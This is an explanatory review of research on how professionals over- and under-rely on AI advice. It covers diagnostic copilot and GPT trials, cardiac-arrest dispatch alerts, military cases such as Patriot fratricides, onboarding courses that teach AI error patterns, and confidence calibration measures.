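A professional who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it alone. Most of the experiments above cannot separate these errors from those the AI caused, but one on family doctors can. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty. A copilot built on GPT-4o listened to each conversation and kept an updated list of likely diagnoses. It ran in every consultation, but in 120 of them the doctor could not see its list.

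Those 120 consultations show how often doctors reach the copilot's answer on their own. The counts below compare the doctor's first-choice diagnosis with the copilot's leading suggestions. The researchers report the totals, and subtraction gives the figures for right suggestions.

| First diagnosis matched... | List visible | List hidden |
|---|---|---|
| a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
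| a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

The copilot doesn't account for all of the 57%, even though that figure is close to the surgeons' 60.6%. Doctors who never saw the list made the same mistakes 40% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms can lead both doctors and software to the wrong answer. That leaves a gap of about 16 points attributable to the copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate runs from a 3-point reduction to a 37-point increase.

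On these rough figures, showing the list raised the doctors' agreement with the copilot's right suggestions by about 18 points, nearly as much as with its wrong ones. The doctors still benefited, because the copilot was right more often than not. The share of consultations in which a doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 65% to 75%, and the average consultation took 35 seconds longer.

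The benefit depended on how hard the case was. Visible advice raised accuracy by an estimated 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 in the easiest quarter. This pattern would be important if it held up, because it suggests that AI advice does the most harm where doctors least need it. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined hard cases as those that doctors without the copilot tended to get wrong, then used those same results as the baseline for doctors with the copilot. Cases that the unassisted doctors got wrong by chance would therefore count as hard and seem to show a large benefit, while cases they got right by chance would count as easy and seem to show harm. The researchers treat the analysis as exploratory. The doctors without advice also had no reference works to consult, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

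### Right advice that professionals refuse

Doctors with access to a highly accurate AI can perform much worse than the AI does alone, although warnings about automation bias lead people to expect similar performance. In the 2024 trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was 16 points above the control group after adjustment.

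The trial does not quite establish that this was under-reliance, because some physicians may never have received the advice that would have helped them, and so could not have rejected it. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, but the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask, and some may have typed in a narrow question.

A trial with a newer model, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), closes this gap. It recruited 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult kidney cases. Participants in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had prepared in advance, and could then revise their answers. Everyone in this group saw the same advice on a given case, so the advice didn't depend on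 how well they could prompt the model.

In 178 instances, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, an under-reliance rate of 52%. Overall, 57.5% of answers in the AI group included the right diagnosis, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

The refusals were partly understandable, because participants had no record of GPT-5's performance on such cases, and a specialist who has just worked through a case has reasons for her answer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews in which physicians described filtering an AI's output through their existing reasoning. Most people would want a doctor to do this, but if that reasoning caused her error, it will also tend to make her reject the correction.

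In the same trial, only one of 69 right first answers turned wrong after a participant saw wrong advice. This is reassuring, but the true over-reliance rate is probably higher than one in 69. The rate should count only right first answers that were followed by wrong advice, and the 69 appear to include all the right first answers in the AI group, even those on which GPT-5 was also right. (About a quarter of first answers were right, and a quarter of the group's share of the 556 evaluations is roughly 70.)

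The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the control group's 37.2%, although random assignment should have made the two similar. People who expect advice may put less effort into their first attempt, or the difference may be due to chance. Either way, comparing the two groups is a safer way to judge the benefit than looking at the AI group's rise from 25.4% to 57.5%.

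Bentegeac and colleagues also summarise two other trials from 2026. Everett and colleagues tested two ways for clinicians and an AI to work through a case together, and Qazi and colleagues gave doctors in a lower-middle-income country access to a language model after a course in AI literacy. The results of these two trials, the 2024 trial and the nephrology trial are as follows.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
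|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial of GPT-4 access | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | not given | |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column shows people's improvement with AI divided by the improvement they would have made by simply adopting its answers. The trials used different cases and scoring rules, so small differences between rows mean little. But the 2024 result now looks like the exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, treats the 2024 trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has not been shown to help with such work, but the newer trials make that conclusion out of date. Still, none of them found that clinicians with an AI did as well as the AI alone.

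The choice of model cannot explain the whole change, because physicians also improved with GPT-4 responses from 2023 in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions. They answered two before and after reading a prepared GPT-4 response, and the other two before and after asking the model their own questions. Average scores rose by about 18 points. On the most urgent question, whether to send the patient to the emergency department, only 12% were right at first. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study used a single case and had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI. The results do suggest that physicians will change their minds in response to an older model too, at least when its answer is in front of them.

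### Alerts during emergency calls

Doctors in these trials had time to read an explanation, but an emergency dispatcher may have a minute or so to work out from a frightened caller whether someone's heart has stopped. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an AI that monitored such calls in Copenhagen. When the AI detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

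The model processed about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242, of which 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests when they saw an alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 when they did not (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Dispatchers therefore failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests even with an alert on the screen.

The model detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. A dispatcher who learned to discount the alerts would therefore usually have been right on any given call.

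Whether it was the right policy depends on how the harm of a missed arrest compares with the harm of a false alarm. By the threshold rule set out earlier, an alert with a 17.8% chance of being right is worth acting on if a missed arrest is more than about 4.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. It almost certainly is, since a patient in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, while a false alarm might mean a few more questions or some unnecessary chest compressions. The chance would be lower on calls where the dispatcher had already asked the obvious questions and heard nothing worrying, but it could fall a good deal and the alert would still be worth acting on.

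Blomberg's trial measured whether dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, but did not record why an alert failed to change a decision. Some dispatchers may have read the alert and disagreed, while others may have been too busy with the caller to take it in. The alerts also had little room to improve recognition, since dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model flagged without help. The result is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than people sometimes claim.

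In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who worried about unreliable technology, loss of professional autonomy and extra friction in their work. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people in emergencies often disregard tools that seem cumbersome or slow. If that was the problem in Copenhagen, a more accurate model alone would not fix it.

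### Military experiments and accidents

The best-known experiments on military decisions used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave them advice from a human or an AI that they could accept or reject. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

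If the pattern carries over to armed forces, a short introduction to AI could make some people more likely to follow its advice blindly. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than teaching them. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways, such as education. And survey respondents lose nothing if they call a friendly aircraft hostile, a mistake that could lead a soldier to kill a colleague.

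In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel real by showing participants images of the civilian victims of drone strikes before putting them in charge of a simulated drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then had to remember how one picture had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could then change their minds.

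The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with people, they reversed their decision in a majority of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They were easy to sway because they had seen the pictures only briefly and could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory. A trained analyst who could replay the footage would be better able to judge the advice. The experiment seems most relevant to analysts who have only seconds to look, because they might not have that advantage.

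The best-documented cases of trained crews making real decisions on a machine's advice involve the Patriot, an American air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The Patriot of 2003 followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was automation and not AI in the modern sense, but its operators still had to decide within moments whether to believe its classification.

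*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, reported that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their unit also lacked the communication links through which others might have corrected them. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

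The crew were fully trained, but the inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. A Pentagon advisory board made a similar criticism of the whole system in its 2005 *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance*, describing a largely automatic way of operating in which operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

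Blaming the deaths on automation bias alone is therefore misleading. The crews did roughly what their instructors had taught them to do, but the system's classifications deserved much less trust over Iraq than in the war it was designed for. The transponder and the missing links also contributed. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software and displays as well as the training.

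### Reporting on current military use

Most of what is known about how long people now spend reviewing AI-supported targets comes from journalists and their sources. The most widely repeated figure comes from *Lavender*, Abraham's 2024 report for +972 Magazine on an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One unnamed intelligence officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target before approving it and had "zero added value as a human". Abraham's sources also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

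Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that the military was now approving hundreds a week (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies*, February 2025). He did not say how many people now share the work, so his figures don't give a time per target.

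The human check worked in one case from the same investigation. An intelligence officer recalled that an AI had mistaken the students on a list for potential militants. The list was a spreadsheet of about 1,000 names headed "finals" in Arabic, and it was the only incriminating item in those people's files. He recognized it as an exam list, but he worried that young officers under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions.

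The number of targets that American forces struck in Iran in 2026 doesn't show how long each decision took either. Even a reliable time per decision would not show whether reviewers relied too much on the system, because twenty seconds may be ample to confirm a target that other analysts have studied for a week, but far too little if nobody else has looked at it. Estimating over-reliance requires knowing how often reviewers approved targets that a careful check would have ruled out. Armed forces could measure this by inserting known errors into exercises, but these reports contain no such results.

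### What expertise changes

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study scored more than twice as high as the inexperienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of 28 pathology experts, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases, and the more experienced experts relied less on the AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* compares its participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists, looking at images in their own specialty, relied little on AI advice overall, and more on right advice than on wrong.

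Much of the spread between 7% and 60% comes from what the researchers counted. The pathology figure covers errors that people would probably not have made without the AI, while the surgeons' figure covers every wrong overlay they accepted, including any that matched their own mistaken view. The setting also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A 7% rate from one hospital department may therefore not apply in another.

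When an AI is wrong, experts are more likely to have the right answer already and more willing to stick to it. That willingness is a drawback when the expert is wrong. The radiologists who read knee scans in Campagner's study almost never followed their AI into error, but they also rejected most of its valid corrections. In the nephrology trial, experience made no detectable difference to how much people gained from GPT-5, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

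Experts also have less to gain from advice. In the copilot study, the doctors who did worst without help improved by about 35 points with it, while those who did best showed no clear change. As with the hard cases, chance probably exaggerates the contrast. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* similarly reports that surgeons without an advanced skills certificate recognised more injuries in operation videos when an AI highlighted the anatomy. Certified surgeons recognised 70.4% of injuries with the highlighting and 84.6% without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons or interrupt how they search an image.

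Expertise in medicine or air defence is also different from expertise in a particular system. The Patriot crew knew how to fight a missile attack, but they also needed to know how often their equipment mistook an aircraft for a missile. The most experienced readers in Dratsch's study knew a great deal about mammograms, but the AI was right on all of the first ten images they read with it.

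## Preparing people before they first use the system

New users often see a run of correct suggestions first, as Dratsch's radiologists did. An AI that errs in 5% of cases has about a 60% chance of getting its first ten right, so a new user can easily finish a shift without seeing it fail.

### Why experience is slow

Suppose a failure occurs in a proportion $p$ of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ cases is

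$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A doctor would need to see 59 cases to have a 95% chance of meeting a failure that occurs in 5% of cases, and 299 to have the same chance of meeting one that occurs in 1%. If she reads 20 scans a shift with the AI, that means three shifts for the more common failure and fifteen for the rarer one. A single encounter seldom reveals a pattern, and she would need 124 cases to have the same chance of meeting the more common failure three times. These figures assume that she finds out whenever the AI is wrong, but on a ward the true diagnosis may emerge days later, on someone else's shift, or never.

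People start trusting long before they have this evidence. In 1996 Meyerson and colleagues described how members of temporary teams, who have no history together, trust one another from the outset, and called this swift trust. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, apply the idea to teams of people and AI. People extend trust provisionally, going by the system's role and how professional and competent it seems, and the trust can collapse quickly if the system behaves unclearly or inconsistently. (Their paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment.)

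People can probably learn less from these cues about an AI than about a colleague. A stranger in a surgeon's gown has passed years of examinations and can say when a case is outside her field, whereas a well-designed screen looks equally professional whether the reading on it is good or bad. Reputation helps a little more, but it describes average performance, and its effect on trust may not last. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an experiment in which telling people an AI's accuracy affected their trust, but the effect faded quickly once they had watched the AI at work.

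### What makes an error boundary learnable

A newcomer needs to know the AI's error boundary, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define as a function that marks each case $x$, together with the AI's answer $h(x)$, as right or wrong:

$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\}$$

Users form their own version of this function from the features they can see. Bansal and colleagues studied what makes that easy by having online workers inspect objects on a virtual assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right verdict, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for using the button. Nobody could learn to judge the objects unaided, so the only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin was wrong.

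One worker's record shows how slow this can be. Marvin erred on every small circle and on nothing else. The worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake on a small red one, the worker finally worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

Workers earned more when one rule described all of Marvin's errors (red squares, say) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). They earned less as the number of visible features grew. Inconsistent errors also made learning harder. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the cases that fit the error pattern and never on other cases, workers still improved with practice. When it erred on 85% of the cases that fit and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed near half.

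The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's verdict was now worth only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who stopped accepting altogether lost very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which makes the learning curves look better. Still, a hospital choosing between two systems of similar accuracy should probably prefer the one whose errors are easier to describe. Few researchers have followed this up, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that little work compares different patterns of AI error.

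People who know when an AI fails can sometimes prevent the failure as well as reject the bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the AIs. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood such a rule made better choices about when to use the AI, and they could also prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that quadrant. Similarly, a doctor who knows that her AI fails on blurred scans can ask for a new scan if there is time.

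### Teaching the boundary directly

An onboarding course is meant to teach people the AI's error boundary so that they don't have to discover it themselves. Its designers run the AI on old cases with known answers and look for groups of cases it handles badly. They then describe each group in words. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call these "behaviour descriptions" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The designers teach the descriptions using selected cases and feedback, then test people on new cases.

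In a 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues, 50 people answered nine questions about Wikipedia passages, which an algorithm had selected to represent the AI's strengths and weaknesses. After each question, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote a rule in their own words about when to use the AI. The researchers had simulated the AI and made the boundary between its strengths and weaknesses unusually clear. It was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others.

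Even so, only 25 of the 50 wrote down the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, and the others scored 53.5. They may have been better readers, so the gap doesn't prove that the lessons helped. Even they often failed to follow the lessons they had written down. Overall, people who took the course scored about the same as people who skipped it (58.2 against 57.6). This comparison slightly favors those who skipped the course, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while those who took the course could not.

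Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the descriptions. They first recorded how well people did without the AI and when they chose to use it. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases where people tended to use the AI when they shouldn't have or ignore it when it would have helped. A language model described each group, then revised the description using similar cases from outside the group and atypical cases from inside it. In one example, the first draft described highways at night in any weather, and the revision added that the roads were clear of traffic.

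Learners then worked through a lesson on each group. They decided a case, saw whether they and the AI were right, and read the description with a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong. The researchers tried this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road images and answering multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5. The figures are percentages of right answers.

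| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together, no lessons | Together, after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| Exam questions | 52.8 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 74.4 |

On the images, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, and people who had taken them also decided faster (5.9 seconds per image against 7.8). It isn't clear which part of the course helped, because people who took a comparison course with practice cases and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4%, which is hard to distinguish statistically from either figure. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was too much better than the people at answering them, and that its short explanations often already indicated uncertainty.

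### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to discover why the lessons had failed with a language model. One possibility was that its errors were too scattered to teach. To check, they defined two measures. Let $D_w$ be the cases the AI got wrong, $D_c$ the cases it got right, and $G$ the cases that share some pattern. Then

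$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|D_w|} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|G \cap D_c|}$$

Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall inside the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers inside the pattern divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong. In the earlier example, the doctor disagreed with the AI 100 times, and the AI was wrong in 30 of those cases. Blurred scans accounted for 24 of the 30 errors and for 16 of the cases where the AI was right. Blur therefore has a coverage of 24/30, or 80%, and an error ratio of 24/16, or 1.5, which makes it an excellent pattern to teach. "Difficult scans" might have even higher coverage, but nobody could act on such a pattern.

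Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, and looked for such patterns in exam questions sorted by subject and school maths problems sorted by skill. Two health subjects accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors in health, and five maths skills accounted for 37.6% of its errors in the school problems. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill met the threshold. It accounted for 11.2% of the errors, so even someone who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of almost nine in ten. If this holds more widely, courses will have fewer error patterns to teach as models improve.

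The researchers recommend setting the threshold to suit the stakes. A doctor, for example, may want a warning even if the AI is wrong only one time in four. But both measures leave out the user's own error rate. An AI that is wrong on a third of some kind of case is still more accurate than a user who would be wrong on half of them, so a course that teaches her to avoid the AI on those cases will make her decisions worse. The 2023 algorithm handled this better because it compared the AI with people.

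Another possibility was that the automated descriptions were poor. Stringham's team ran four methods on the AI's errors and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well their descriptions matched the known patterns. Showing GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25, and the researchers consider descriptions that score around 3 potentially misleading. One description meant for problems on multiplying and dividing fractions was a warning about addition and subtraction. The ratings also do not penalise invented patterns, which would teach people to reject good advice.

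### Predicting errors without deciding better

The team then repeated the exam-question lessons with a different test. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends, looked at 20 questions before and after the lessons. They recorded whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain, but did not answer the questions. Eighteen participants became better at predicting where the AI would fail. The average gain was 11 points among those with graduate training in computer science and 20 points among the rest.

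This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There was no control group, and people saw the same questions twice. Five of the questions matched none of the taught patterns, and the correct response to these was "uncertain", which nobody could have known before the lessons. The score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If the researchers counted them with the rest, they alone would have added about 16 points to the average, so most of the improvement may come from questions on which people were almost certain to improve.

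The lessons also did some harm. People became much better at predicting the AI's errors on elementary maths (from 60% to 92%) but much worse on moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%). The lessons had not mentioned moral scenarios, but they had taught that the AI did well on questions related to sociology, and people seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. A doctor who hears that an AI is reliable on head scans might assume that this includes children's head scans, which could be a fatal mistake.

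Stringham and colleagues did not measure how well people and the AI did together, so the contrast is between their study and the 2023 study, which tested different people. The simplest explanation is that people can know the AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. People working alone got only 52.8% of the exam questions right, so someone who was right to ignore GPT-3.5 often still answered incorrectly. For the same reason, telling a junior doctor to distrust the AI on blurred scans may achieve nothing if she can't read them either, so she also needs to know whom to call.

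### What current models get wrong

The language models in these studies are old, so warnings about their arithmetic would be out of date. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

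Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most often the models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. This pattern is easy to remember and has high coverage, but across all 18 models, about 83% of answers to the basic vision questions were right, an error ratio of only 0.2. A user who stopped trusting all model answers about images would reject about five right answers for every wrong one. It makes more sense to check counts and positions when they matter. People are well placed to do this because they found vision questions easiest, although a typical question took them about a minute.

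Narrower patterns are harder to find. A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and about half of the shortfall came from models that answered the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. For a user, this resembles the hardest condition in Bansal's game, since any rule she might use to separate reliable cases from unreliable ones would leave errors in both groups. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistent on each question, but its failures depended more on the particular question than on the kind of question. Seeing a model succeed on one case is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on the next similar one.

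Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their error rates are higher than a user would see in everyday work. They also tested general-purpose models, mostly on generated images, and a specialised scan reader may fail quite differently. A hospital therefore has to look for its system's error patterns on its own cases.

### Learning how sure to be of oneself

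People deciding whether to follow an AI also need a realistic view of their own judgment. A doctor who is always 95% sure will rarely see a reason to defer. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people can learn to make their own stated probabilities better calibrated by watching an AI.

The researchers had 300 novices judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. The novices first judged 100 cells, learning the true answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without the AI or any feedback. The AI was about 94% accurate for all three groups of 100 people, but each group saw a different display. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities,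 which matched its accuracy and were usually close to 0% or 100%. A control group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The other groups' errors hardly changed, including those of the group that saw an AI that was rightly certain. All three groups had started out overconfident. People were right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or lower or 90% or higher.

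The cautious group learned to be less sure of everything, which helped because they had been too sure of nearly everything. They got no better than the other groups at telling which cells were hard, and classification accuracy rose by about three points in every group. An expert who is already cautious might gain nothing from this training, or might do worse. The experiment took most people nearly an hour, tested them the same day and did not measure whether they later used an AI's advice more wisely. It supports using cautious probabilities in training, provided that learners know about the adjustment, but what to display during real decisions is a separate question.

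### A ten-minute briefing

None of these studies tested a ten-minute briefing on working professionals, so any design has to borrow from longer courses for other people. The nine practice questions in the 2021 study added about ten minutes, which suggests that a ten-minute briefing has room for three or four cases alongside everything else.

Mozannar and colleagues showed people a "human-AI card" before their lessons, which is a useful starting point. It lists the AI's inputs, outputs and training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's performance on particular kinds of case. Information about where the AI fails is useful only if users can recognise those cases before they know the answer, as they can with blurry images. The card for the traffic-light task did not meet this condition. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and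 86% on images with none, but a person who knew how many traffic lights there were would not need the AI.

| Part of the briefing | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What the AI receives, what it produces and what information it lacks | No direct test. Everyone in the 2023 experiments saw the card, so its own effect is unknown. |
| How often the AI and comparable staff are right on local cases | Weak. Stated accuracy affects trust at first, but the effect fades. |
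| One or two failure patterns, each with something to do about it | The best supported part, though mixed: a gain on images, none on exam questions. Nobody tested adding the action. |
| Three or four practice cases with feedback, including AI errors | Part of the course that worked, but its separate contribution is unclear. |
| A case that looks as if a taught pattern covers it but lies outside | No test. The mistakes about moral scenarios suggest a need for it. |
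| The learner repeats the rules and the instructor corrects them | Indirect. Half of the learners in 2021 wrote down the wrong rules, and those with the right ones scored higher. |

The preparation can leave out a general introduction to AI. It would use up the available time, and in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias.

A colleague might tell the doctor on her first night (the figures here are invented): "This tool looks for bleeds on head scans. It uses only the image, not the notes. On last year's adult scans it was right 92% of the time and our junior doctors 88%, but on blurred images the tool was right only 60% of the time. If the image is blurred, repeat the scan or ring the radiologist. We haven't checked it on children, and it makes other mistakes that we can't predict. Now look at these four scans and tell me when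 you'd follow it."

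## Showing how sure the system is on each case

A briefing like this covers only known failures. If a scan is sharp and comes from an adult, the briefing gives the doctor no particular reason to doubt the AI, although the AI will still misread some of these scans. Developers try to fill this gap by attaching a measure of uncertainty to each output. The measure is useful only if it is accurate for the case in front of the doctor and she can read it and act on it in the time she has.

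### Where a confidence figure comes from

Most classifiers produce a confidence figure as a by-product. A neural network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The screen usually shows the largest softmax value as the model's confidence. The softmax formula includes no comparison between this value and how often the model is right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls softmax values pseudo-probabilities for this reason.

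Developers test the figures by running the model on cases that have known answers and were not in its training data, then grouping its outputs by confidence. Here is an invented result for 100 scans.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |

Plotting actual accuracy against stated confidence gives a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, while this one runs below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to a single number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs $n_m$ in each group:

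$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

For the table this is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, an average error of 7.5 points.

A low ECE does not make the figures useful, since the model in the table, which is right 76 times in 100, could achieve zero by attaching 76% to every output. The Brier score takes account of this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

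$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The overconfident model in the table scores 0.164, and the one that always gives 76% scores 0.182. The overconfident model does better because its figures at least separate its better outputs from its worse ones. If the developers correct those figures to 50%, 70% and 90%, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.158.

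Such corrections take little computation. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same constant before applying softmax, which makes the resulting probabilities more or less extreme without changing the model's answers. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, it cut the ECE of a rain-forecasting network from 0.089 to 0.008 and barely changed its accuracy. But a correction holds only on average, over cases like those used to fit it. A model that reads scans can be well calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident on blurred images. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that calibrate a model within many overlapping groups at once, but these often need more data than is available.

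### Estimating what the system has not learned

Softmax values add up to 1 whatever the input. A head-scan classifier given an image of a knee must still divide its confidence among head-scan diagnoses, and it may assign nearly all of that confidence to one diagnosis. Recalibrating the model on ordinary head scans won't fix this, so engineers use several methods to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately.

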